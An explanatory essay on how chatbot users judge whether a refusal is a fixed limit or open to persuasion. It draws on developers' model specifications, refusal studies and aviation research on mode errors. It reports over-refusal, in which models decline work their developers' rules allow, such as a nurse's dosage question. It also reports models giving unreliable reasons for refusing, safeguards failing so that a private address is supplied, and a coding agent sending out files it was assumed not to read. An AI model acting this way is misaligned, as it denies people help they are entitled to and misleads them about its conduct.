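# How Users Judge Whether an AI Refusal Is Fixed or Open to Persuasion

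## What can stand behind a refusal?

In the study of AI chatbots, a refusal is a reply in which the system does not do what the user asked, whether it says so openly or quietly does something else. Suppose a user with a firework display to run on Saturday asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite it, and the whole reply is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The reply is invented, but the question comes from OpenAI's August 2025 post *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. OpenAI chose it because the same words could come from someone preparing a July 4th display, a pupil with a school project or someone building explosives. The user now has to decide whether to give up, send the question again, explain about the display or try a different product.

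Whether it makes sense to keep trying after a refusal depends on the kind of refusal, which the user cannot see. Some refusals mark a hard limit, which the developer (the company that made the model) intends no message in the conversation to change. Others are negotiable, meaning that the developer intends legitimate context, a clarification or a changed setting to be able to change them. A user who mistakes a negotiable refusal for a hard limit misses help that the developer was willing to give. A user who makes the opposite mistake may waste time arguing, and may look to the company like someone attempting a jailbreak, a deliberate effort to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to withhold.

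A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The developer, and often a second company, adds instructions, tools and checks. A refusal can come from the model or from any of these additions, and what would change it depends on its source.

### Where refusals come from

The simplest reason for a refusal is a missing capability or tool. A chatbot without web access cannot look up tonight's trains, however the user words the request. The user may still be able to get an answer by turning on web search, which some products allow, or by using an account on a paid plan that includes it. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to say explicitly when an instruction is beyond its abilities and then attempt the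 rest of the request. However, a chatbot's statement that it cannot do something does not prove that it lacks the ability.

A refusal can also come from training. Before release, the developer trains the model on many requests paired with the desired replies, including refusals. The model develops a tendency to decline similar requests, without consulting a list of banned topics. This tendency responds to the whole text of the conversation, so the user's words can change the outcome, and the developer often wants them to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason: a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and it rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent. The firework user who mentions Saturday's display has supplied a fact the model lacked. The model cannot check that fact, so developers do not let context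 decide every case.

OpenAI responded to the firework problem by changing its training method. Refusal-based training had trained models to either answer or decline. Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, focuses on whether the reply itself is safe, so the model can give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. The user may then see a soft refusal, which redirects or answers only in part without plainly saying no.

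Trained dispositions also lead models to over-refuse, which means refusing requests that the developer's own rules allow. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and it counts a reply that offers ethical questions to consider first as a violation. That reply is also a refusal. A model that follows the developer's rules is not over-refusing, even if the user thinks a rule is foolish.

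OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its rules. Training can be out of date with the latest version of the rules, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and can never cover every situation users bring. A model can also give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly in a setting unlike the ones it trained on. Any of these could leave a model too strict on one subject and too lax on another.

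Many people meet a model inside another company's product, such as a shop's customer-service chat. The shop writes instructions that take priority over anything the customer types, and the customer usually cannot read them. If the shop has told the model to discuss only orders, the model will refuse the firework question because it is off topic, not because it involves explosives. OpenAI's documents call such a business a "developer", which is easily confused with OpenAI itself. OpenAI gives these businesses wide latitude, trusting that the ones that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Nothing the customer types should change such a limit, but the business can remove it by editing its instructions, and the customer can take the question to a general-purpose chatbot, where the same model may answer it.

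A filter is a separate program that checks messages to the model or replies from it and blocks those it classifies as unacceptable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such filters from safeguards built into the model. If a user's explanation reaches the filter at all, it is just more text to classify. Rewording may change the result, but the filter does not request clarification, and the user seldom learns which phrase triggered it. Ordinary settings do not turn the filter off, although a developer can loosen it for vetted accounts.

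*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful requests each. In 2% of cases, an error message showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. The models complied fully or partly in 21% of cases, and in the remaining 77% or so, the model itself did not deliver what the prompt asked for. The models' own behaviour therefore accounted for nearly all the refusals in that test. But the researchers reached the models through a programming interface, and a consumer app may have more filters, so the 2% is a poor guide to how often filters block requests in ChatGPT on a phone.

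Finally, a developer can decide that nobody in the conversation may lift a limit. The developer has to enforce this kind of absolute rule through the same training and filters, so it can fail in the same ways. OpenAI calls its highest level of rules "root". Most of these rules are prohibitions, and neither users nor the businesses that deploy its models can override them. OpenAI reserves the next level, "system", for itself and uses it to vary the rules by product or by traits of the user such as age. The two levels seem the same to a user in a chat, because no argument is supposed to change either. But a restriction that OpenAI applies to users under 18 may not apply to an adult's account, so correcting the account can lift a restriction when arguing in the chat cannot. A developer's rules can also come from the law. Dai and colleagues give the example of China, which requires AI-generated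 content to reflect "core socialist values".

### Why the same request can get two answers

A language model builds each reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. OpenAI's 2025 Spec describes the model's messages as "sampled from the language model". Suppose that after the firework question, openings that lead to a refusal have a combined probability of 30%, and those that lead to an answer have 70%. About three in ten users who send exactly the same words will then get a refusal, and the rest will get an answer with no sign that a refusal was possible. The first few words strongly affect the outcome because each new token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" seldom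 turns into instructions. Asking for a fresh reply to the same request, which is called resampling, can easily change the outcome if the request is near the border, but will almost never change it if the model declines the request 999 times in a thousand.

Besides chance, an answer can change because of the context around the request, and the user may not know what that context includes. According to OpenAI's 2025 Spec, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts it down to the newest and most relevant parts. If a user explained about the display at the start of a long chat, that explanation may no longer affect the answer.

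Developers also change their models and policies, sometimes without announcing it. Dai and colleagues built a system that asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the models. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues tentatively link both shifts to the news of those weeks, but a record of refusals cannot be used to determine what changed inside OpenAI. A user can therefore get an answer in July and a refusal in September to the same request.

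### Meant to be fixed, and fixed in practice

Calling a refusal "fixed" can mean that the developer intended the limit to be firm, or that the limit holds in practice when people try again or push. Either can be true without the other, and the table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Holds in practice | Gives way in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit: the developer intends no message to change it | After watching a film, a teenager asks how to build a bomb. The chatbot declines, and it declines again each time the question comes back that evening. | A man asks for the home address of a woman he met once. The chatbot declines on Monday and supplies the address on Tuesday. |
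| Negotiable refusal: the developer means legitimate context or a changed setting to be able to change it | A nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. The developer's rules allow the answer, but the chatbot declines however fully she explains. | A user asks for a string of insults. The chatbot declines, then writes them once he explains that he wants it to roast him at his own birthday party. |

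The bomb and the birthday roast cause no confusion because the system behaves as its developer planned. The other two cases mislead users. The man with the address got his answer because a safeguard failed, which does not mean that the developer allows it. The nurse has met an over-refusal, which looks to her exactly like a fixed refusal.

Some of the results from Li and colleagues probably belong in the cell with the home address. The 16 models they tested fully complied with 17% of requests that a standard scheme of harm categories had marked as unsafe. It is harder to say how many of those were real failures, because each developer has its own rules, which may permit some of what the scheme marks.

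OpenAI treats the proper answer to the firework question as dependent on the user's apparent intent. A flat refusal therefore belongs in the lower row, but this doesn't determine which column the user will be in.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Two large developers publish documents that show, at least in outline, which limits they intend to be absolute. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its document a constitution. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reserves the term "hard constraints" for things Claude should never do. Most of the text describes the factors and priorities that Anthropic wants Claude to weigh when judging a situation as a whole.

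When Anthropic announced the constitution, it explained why it uses both bright lines and judgement. Bright lines can make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and the company uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviours. But people or models can apply a rule badly in a situation its writers did not anticipate, or follow it too rigidly. Outside the hard constraints, then, a refusal from Claude should result from weighing the considerations in the case, and a new fact from the user can change those considerations. Claude may still find the user's reasons too weak to change its answer.

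OpenAI relies more on a ranking of rules. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. It treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are avoiding harm, honesty with users, support for people's own choices, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is for models to exercise good judgment where their instructions run out while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the boundaries, the businesses that build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and businesses can change, with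 firm limits only where people need protection.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged despite the new values. Root-level rules still come only from the Spec itself. When OpenAI describes the purpose of these rules, it now puts more weight on preventing the exposure of private personal information and violations of law, and less on preventing physical harm.

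Below the firm limits, OpenAI distinguishes two strengths of default. A user can override a user-level rule, but only by saying so. For example, the model is objective by default, and a user can ask it to argue one side of a question, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. Guidelines are weaker, and context alone can override them. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which lifts the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentions it. So a user can sometimes get past a default with one plain sentence, and OpenAI regards this as the system working properly. A request for help with making a bomb falls under a firm limit, which the user should not be able to override by asking.

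A rule's place in the ranking can also change. In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects", which concerns the unintended consequences of a model's actions, from the root level to the user level. On paper, this lets users override a rule that they previously could not. Mowshowitz regretted the move but relayed an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Either way, a limit described as "absolute" is absolute only in a particular edition, and OpenAI revises the document.

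OpenAI assigns each section of its Spec a level of authority, and it hopes that a public target will help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". In principle, the firework user could find the relevant section and check whether context is supposed to matter. Anthropic's constitution gives users less to look up, because outside the hard constraints the outcome depends on judgment in the particular case. But even OpenAI's labels help only a user who already knows which rule produced the refusal, and they don't help with a refusal that came from a shop's private instructions. OpenAI also acknowledges that the Spec describes the model, while monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers also shape what users get, and that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

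The chat window doesn't show which of these levels a refusal comes from. A model can say "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" because it lacks a tool, because a shop has instructed it to stick to orders, or because OpenAI has a rule that it will not relax for anyone. The same words can come from trained caution that the user could resolve with one more sentence about Saturday's display, or from random variation that regenerating the reply would reverse. A filter sometimes produces an error message instead, like those Li and colleagues recorded, but a product can replace it with the usual apology.

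## How do people judge what state a machine is in?

A chatbot user who gets an unexplained refusal has to guess the machine's internal state from what appears on the screen. Decades earlier, researchers studied calculator users and airline pilots who had a similar problem. Much of that work applies to chatbots, but a chatbot's state is harder to judge than a calculator's or an autopilot's.

### Mental models

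A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why, used to predict what it will do next. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman contrasted it with a conceptual model, the accurate, consistent and complete account of a system that a designer or teacher draws up. Norman (1983) explains in *Some Observations on Mental Models* that people form their mental models by using a system and keep adjusting them until they get workable results, even if the models are still wrong.

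Norman watched people do arithmetic on three kinds of hand-held calculator while they thought aloud, then asked them how the machines worked. They were reasonably experienced, yet they pressed the CLEAR key far more than they needed to. Some said that a single press doesn't always work. Others said that the calculator had several registers, its internal stores for numbers, and that the second and third presses might clear those. The second explanation was nearly right for the simplest calculator, which took two presses to clear everything. The other two kinds didn't need clearing before a new problem, but people cleared them anyway. One person who needed to clear the display halfway through a problem balked, unsure whether that would erase the stored numbers too.

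Norman concluded from this and other observations that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details and mix up similar devices. They also keep "superstitious" rules, which seem to work even if they make no sense. Following these rules can be sensible, since an extra key press takes almost no effort and saves the user from remembering which calculators need it. A chatbot user who begins every request by explaining why they are asking may be following a similar rule.

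Norman thought a useful mental model should correspond to things the person can observe about the system. But in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, Norman (1988) observed that people form explanations from even the slightest clue. A chatbot's one-line apology is such a clue, and it gives the user very little to check an explanation against.

These explanations affect how people use conversational systems. For *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024), researchers asked people about their mental models before and after they used a dialogue system to complete a task. The models had a significant effect on how people interacted with the system, and conversations succeeded more often when the system adapted to what its user expected. People can also form a mental model before they type anything. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment with an AI writing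 assistant, researchers gave 48 people one of two descriptions of the system to shape their mental models. They recruited people who knew little about such tools because experienced users often already have their own models.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system that determines what an input does. With Caps Lock on, for example, the A key types a capital letter. Someone who types a password without noticing the Caps Lock light makes a mode error, an action that would have been right in a different mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on human error, treats mode errors as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

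Mode errors became a serious problem when airlines bought aircraft that could largely fly themselves. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots used the flight management system, a computer that can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude, each suited to different circumstances, and the pilot has to know which one is active.

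Sarter and Woods use a 1990 crash at Bangalore to show how easily a crew can lose track of the automation's mode. In their reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude without expecting this to change the mode. But in that phase of flight, selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previously selected one switches the system into a mode called OPEN DESCENT. The engines went to idle, the programmed altitude limits no longer applied, and the aircraft descended steeply to maintain its speed. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

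Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe "automation surprises", times on ordinary flights when the system did something they had not expected. Of these, 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports concerned "uncommanded" mode changes. In the most common case, a pilot has set the aircraft to climb or descend at a certain rate. If that rate takes the airspeed too far from its target, the system switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. The aircraft may then start climbing or descending at a very different rate, although nobody has touched the controls.

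Mode awareness means knowing which mode a system is in and what it will therefore do next. It is much harder to maintain when a system has indirect modes, which change without an action by the user. For example, a pilot can remember every button they have pressed and still be wrong about the mode.

In another 54 reports, the computer rejected what the pilot typed, which is close to a chatbot's refusal. The airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry. The computer would have accepted the request in another format, but it displayed "Invalid Entry", which pilots said didn't help them find the right one. They were often short of time, and in some cases the rejected entries contributed to the aircraft violating an altitude restriction.

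Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with something to report may have been more likely to reply. The counts are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems existed than of how common they were.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

A survey can't reveal gaps in knowledge that pilots don't know they have, so Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on ordinary routes, and six were finishing their training for it. The researchers chose events and questions that would show whether each pilot understood what the automation was doing.

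Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. The pilot would have to disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. Below 64 knots, it keeps pushing the thrust levers towards takeoff power, even if the pilot pulls them back. From 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

Sixteen of the 20 left that step out. They described pulling the throttles back, reversing the thrust and braking by hand, which makes sense once the aircraft has passed 64 knots. When the researchers asked specifically about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised what they had missed, so they had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. One of the four who answered correctly was following what he took to be standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if he skipped the step.

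The pilots were answering a question rather than stopping a real aircraft. Two said they would have held the levers back by hand, and perhaps others would have done so once they felt the levers move. But Sarter and Woods found similar gaps elsewhere in the flight. When they asked the pilots how to get out of the automatic approach mode after it had locked on to the runway signals, six wrongly thought that pressing its button again would work.

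Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main display showed the loss only by removing some of its markings. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. A person reading a chatbot's soft refusal may have the same difficulty, since part of an answer can be missing without any sign that the system left it out.

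The same pilots were good at routine work. Fewer than six had difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Sarter and Woods think that pilots can hide gaps in their understanding, even from themselves, by sticking to a few familiar methods. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Someone who uses a chatbot every day for recipes and emails may likewise have had little practice at interpreting refusals.

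The aviation researcher Earl Wiener said the three most common questions in automated cockpits were: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, how the crew got into that mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* similarly attributes mode problems to users misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, or being unable to predict what it will do next. Sarter's later review of twenty years of research, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, named poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes.

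### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall at the edge of San Francisco airport. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes a mode change that nobody in the cockpit noticed.

The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. The pilot at the controls, an experienced captain still training on the 777, selected a mode called "flight level change" to bring it down faster. That mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot had already entered 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that height, so the system began to climb.

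The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers by hand switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control the aircraft's speed. But he believed the autothrottle was "always working" and would add power if the aircraft became too slow. It would have done so a few minutes earlier, when it was in its speed mode.

The change to HOLD appeared on the flight mode annunciator, the part of the display that shows the active modes, but the pilot flying, the instructor beside him and a third pilot who was observing all missed it. Lacagnina cites research showing that pilots often miss such changes, especially unexpected ones. The word HOLD also didn't indicate that the pilots now had to control the speed themselves.

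The airspeed reading briefly seemed to confirm the pilot's belief. At 500 feet, where the airline required crews to check that an approach was stable, it was 137 knots, exactly his target and the same reading a working autothrottle would have produced. But the speed was falling fast, and the engines were still at idle. The aircraft's low-speed warning was designed for cruising flight rather than landing, and it came too late. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

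The NTSB blamed the crash partly on mode confusion, but also on the crew's failure to monitor the speed and their delay in deciding to abandon the landing. It listed fatigue and poor supervision as contributing factors. Lacagnina reports that other Asiana pilots and instructors misunderstood the autothrottle much as the pilot did. The NTSB found that both Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately.

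### Folk theories

Few people get any training in the algorithms they use every day. Researchers call users' informal explanations of an opaque algorithm folk theories. For example, someone whose holiday photos get few views might decide that a social network hides posts containing links, and stop including them. Folk theories overlap with mental models. One way to distinguish them is that a folk theory is an explanation people can state and pass on, while a mental model also includes expectations they have never put into words.

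Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, complain that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Téo Sanchez had previously helped review 88 studies of people's mental models of AI. Methods in this field range from interviews and drawings to tests in which people predict what a system will do, which makes results hard to compare.

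Sanchez and colleagues expect generative AI to make the problem worse, because these systems are opaque, adapt to their users and increasingly act on their behalf. In their example, a programmer keeps a list of files that the version-control software should ignore, and assumes that an AI coding agent can't read those files either. If that is wrong, the agent may send sensitive data to another company. The programmer then believes in a fixed limit that doesn't exist, and may never receive a refusal or an error that would correct this belief.

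Refusals could easily lead users to a folk theory that a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer must be checking itself, so the answers it does give are more trustworthy. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people judge answers this way. They asked 599 people to evaluate 18 replies each from an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. The researchers prepared the replies in advance and included both correct answers and hallucinations, which are plausible but false. The refusals stated that the system was unable to answer, and some added that it had found too little or conflicting information.

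Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers, so they were judging the content to some extent. But they didn't rate answers from a system that sometimes refused as more accurate than answers from one that never did. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people did not see the refusals as a sign of caution. The experiment only covered refusals due to missing knowledge, though, and people might draw other conclusions from a refusal based on safety or company policy.

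### Where the cockpit comparison fits chatbots

The aviation research applies most directly when something the user can't see has changed what a request does. In the shop's customer-service chat, which is allowed to discuss only orders, a customer who is refused an answer to the firework question may explain that the display is legal and takes place on Saturday. This is a mode error, because the explanation might work in a general-purpose chatbot but has no bearing on the shop's rule about staying on topic. Like the pilot of Flight 214, the customer is relying on something that is true of the system in a different state.

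A filter can have the same effect. The customer may enter the same words in two products and get a refusal only in the one with the stricter filter.

Earlier messages can also change what a request does, much as the earlier altitude setting did at Bangalore. Suppose someone spends ten minutes complaining to a chatbot about a noisy neighbour and then asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The model processes the question together with the complaints, so it may refuse a question it would have answered in a new chat. The user has changed the system's state without meaning to. If the software shortens a long conversation and drops the user's explanation about Saturday's display, that is closer to an indirect mode change, because the user never withdrew the explanation.

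Chatbot users also have to deal with different software versions, as the 737 pilots did. When Dai and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to repeat Wikipedia passages, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the passage, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. A user who had learned from GPT-4.1 to ask for shorter extracts would have found that rule much less relevant to GPT-5's refusals, even though the chat window might have looked the same.

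### Where the comparison breaks down

Chatbots vary at random in a way that autopilots are not supposed to. A pilot who knows the autothrottle's mode and the aircraft's speed can predict from the system's logic what the thrust levers will do. A chatbot's state determines only the odds of each reply. In the earlier example, the firework question gets a refusal three times in ten. Even a user who knew everything about the model, its instructions and the conversation could answer Wiener's third question, what it will do next, only with a probability.

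This also makes it harder to learn from experience. A pilot whose aircraft responds differently to the same command can infer that its state, or the conditions around it, have changed, but a chatbot can give a different reply when nothing has changed. A user who says "please" and then gets an answer may form a superstition that saying "please" works, which is even harder to test than the one behind the extra presses of CLEAR.

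Some of a chatbot's states lack clear boundaries. The modes of a 737 form a finite set, and an instructor can teach them one by one. Some chatbot states are like this, such as whether web search is on. But a model's trained caution depends on the whole text of the conversation, and a change of wording can make a refusal slightly or much more likely without a clear switch from one mode to another.

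A chatbot user usually has no label or manual that shows whether a refusal is fixed, whereas Flight 214's crew had a label and missed it. OpenAI's published rules don't settle the question, because its models don't always follow them. In Norman's terms, even the developer lacks a complete and accurate conceptual model. Researchers who study what users believe about a refusal therefore often can't tell whether those beliefs are correct. By contrast, Sarter and Woods could mark a pilot's answer wrong because they knew what the autothrottle does below 64 knots.

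Unlike an autopilot, a chatbot also responds to conversation. Sarter and Woods noticed that some pilots entered a new target and expected the aircraft to head for it, as a human colleague would have understood to do, but the pilots also had to activate a mode. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake at least once. Users can often reasonably expect a chatbot to infer what they want. They can state a purpose and leave the model to work out the rest, and an objection to a refusal is new input that may change the next reply.

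How far people treat a chatbot as a colleague may depend on what others have told them about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion presentation affected which mental capacities people thought the models had. The study was not about refusals, but someone who thinks of a chatbot as a companion would plausibly try to persuade it, while someone who thinks of it as a tool would look for a setting to change.

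Finally, a chatbot can reply when the user asks Wiener's second question, why it did that. The reply will probably be fluent and specific, but the model generates it like any other text and may have no record of a filter that blocked the request. Dai and colleagues doubted some of the reasons that models gave for refusing. A user who is told that a passage is too long will still reasonably ask for a shorter one, even if the length had nothing to do with the refusal.

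## What does the wording of a refusal tell the user?

Suppose the firework user gets a longer reply than before: "I can't help with that, because someone could use the information to hurt people." The user can now use the stated reason to decide what to say next. If the worry is that someone might get hurt, mentioning Saturday's display ought to help. If the reason had been a missing tool or a company rule, the same user might not have bothered to mention the display.

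### What a reason implies about a second try

In psychology, an attribution is a person's explanation of why something happened. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* uses the example of Justin, a student who failed a physics exam, to explain two dimensions of attribution that Fritz Heider described in 1958. Locus is whether the cause lies inside Justin, such as a lack of effort, or outside him, such as an unfair exam. Stability is whether the cause will last. A lack of intelligence will still be there at the next exam, but a lack of effort may not be. Bernard Weiner later added controllability, which is whether the person could have changed the cause. Justin could have studied harder, but he could not have made the exam fairer. In Weiner's theory, stability mainly affects what people expect to happen next time, and controllability mainly affects whom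 they blame.

The theory therefore predicts that a user who thinks the cause of a refusal is stable will expect a second try to fail. Control is more complicated than in Justin's case, because the user wants to know whether it lies with the model, the company or themselves. Li and colleagues, who drew on Weiner's work in their study of 16 models, suggest that a stated reason may affect whether people change their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase. But they studied only the models' replies, not users' reactions to them.

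"I can't" implies that the refusal comes from a limit in the chatbot that it can't control. A chatbot without web access will still lack it five minutes later, so arguing looks useless, and a user who wanted it to look up a train timetable would do better to paste the timetable in. But people also say "I can't" as a polite way of saying "I won't", so Li and colleagues classed "I can't help with that" as giving no reason. They counted a refusal as a claim of inability only if it named something the model lacked, such as a tool or information.

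A chatbot that says "I'm not allowed to" attributes its refusal to a rule that someone else made. It resembles a receptionist citing company policy, so there is little point in telling it about the firework display. The user might look for a product with different rules. But the phrase also suggests that the chatbot would help if it could, which might encourage some users to look for an exception. It is unclear from the theory which reading is more common.

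"I won't, because it is harmful" describes a choice, so the cause is internal and controllable. How firm the refusal seems should depend on what makes the request harmful. If someone asks for help with hurting a neighbour, no further fact makes the request acceptable. If the harm depends on who is asking, as with the firework question, the user can add relevant information. This wording also implies that the request is wrong, so users with an innocent purpose may feel accused and want to defend themselves.

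When a chatbot refuses without giving a reason, users have to guess why. Someone who has seen a chatbot change its answer will probably try again, while someone who imagines a list of banned topics will probably stop. Users' behaviour should vary most after this kind of refusal, because it depends so heavily on how each user already thinks chatbots work.

### How models word their refusals

Li and colleagues' August 2026 study shows which of these wordings users are likely to see after a harmful request. The researchers sent every model the same 200 requests, 132 from a safety benchmark and 68 from a collection of real conversations, and coded the 3,200 replies in three layers.

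The first layer records whether the reply delivered all, part or none of what the user asked for. Coders ignored statements about whether the model would comply, because a refusal is sometimes followed by an answer. For replies that delivered nothing, the second layer records the main reason for the refusal. The third records its phrasing, namely whether it was explicit and whether it came with any of eleven features, such as an apology, a hedge or an offer of other help. Two researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed completely on the first two layers. GPT-5.5 then labelled the full set, and it chose the same reason as the researchers for 72 of the 77 hand-coded refusals.

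Coders classified 70% of the refusals as citing ethical reasons, 23% as giving no reason, 6% as citing the model's own rules or policies, and 1% as claiming an inability. Claims of inability were rare partly because every request was for something harmful, rather than something a model may be unable to provide, such as live train times. The policy figure may understate how often users saw policy mentioned, because when a reply gave several reasons, the coders counted only one, usually the one closest to the words of refusal.

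Whether a user sees a reason for a refusal depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. Two Llama models from Meta also mostly refused without giving a reason. These three models were older than most of the others, and Li and colleagues suspect that cruder safety training explains their unexplained refusals. Someone who switches from GPT-4o to Claude may therefore start getting moral explanations for limits that are just as firm as before.

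About 90% of the refusals were explicit, meaning that the model directly declined the request. No model hedged by saying something like "I don't think I can do this", which would be a natural way to signal that a refusal was a close call. The models failed to deliver what the user asked for in 95% of cases involving violent crime, but in only 47% of cases in a category called specialised advice. Refusals in the specialised advice category were just as unhedged, although another model might well have answered.

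OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. An apology was probably never a good clue to whether a refusal was open to persuasion, though it might lead a user to think that the model would rather have helped and so could be persuaded. Claude Opus 3, released in early 2024 when apologies were common, judged users' requests harshly. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbot refusals tended to open contritely and then turn to moral advice about what is "important" or "not appropriate".

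Offering an alternative may be more informative. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it provided something different, such as advice on securing your own account instead of help breaking into someone else's. The user at least learns one thing the model allows, but not how close the original request was to being allowed.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 13 of the models and a partly different set of prompts, and the pattern of features barely changed. But their findings apply to harmful requests, and ordinary requests can get vaguer replies. In Dai and colleagues' Wikipedia test, newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave replies that implied some cooperation but didn't do what the researchers had asked.

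### Hard and soft refusals

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people about this difference in mental health support, where refusals can hurt. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for this support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Thirteen of the users had been refused while seeking support. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

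The interviewed users distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones, which steer the conversation to another topic. One woman, who used a chatbot as a companion, said soft refusals can feel gentler to newcomers. She had learned to recognise their stock phrases in the middle of paragraphs that otherwise seemed to continue the conversation, and she called them "camouflage". She preferred hard refusals because "they're easy to identify", even though the first ones she received made her feel ashamed.

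Her reason resembles the pilots' need for mode awareness, because she wanted to know when the system had switched to a different way of responding. She also said she could tell from a hard refusal that something she had said was "tripping the system". In Weiner's terms, she could control this cause, since she could say it differently next time. So even the bluntest refusal did not seem fixed to her. She could recognize it as a refusal without knowing whether it would change.

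Another user interpreted the same kind of message differently, and thought hard refusals looked "corporate" and clearly separate from the main system. If that is so, the refusal comes from the company, which a user can do little to influence. The user would be right about the separate system if a filter had produced the message.

People also reacted to what they thought the chatbot had chosen to do. One man who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend was furious when it declined to discuss something: "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything." Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online argument, despite knowing that it was a machine with safety protocols, but later came to see the refusal as "just a machine trying to be safe". Weiner's theory would predict that anger fades when a person stops seeing an act as a choice, which two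 interviews can illustrate but not confirm.

The literal words of a refusal sometimes mattered less than predicted. A man remarked to a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, and it replied that it was not able to give medical advice. He felt that the system was no longer on his side, rather than that it lacked an ability, and he began to worry about what the company would do with his information. He had not wanted medical advice, so he thought the refusal was a misunderstanding that a clarifying question would have cleared up. Another user, who asked about a prayer ritual and was told that the chatbot couldn't break curses, also wanted it to ask what people mean before refusing.

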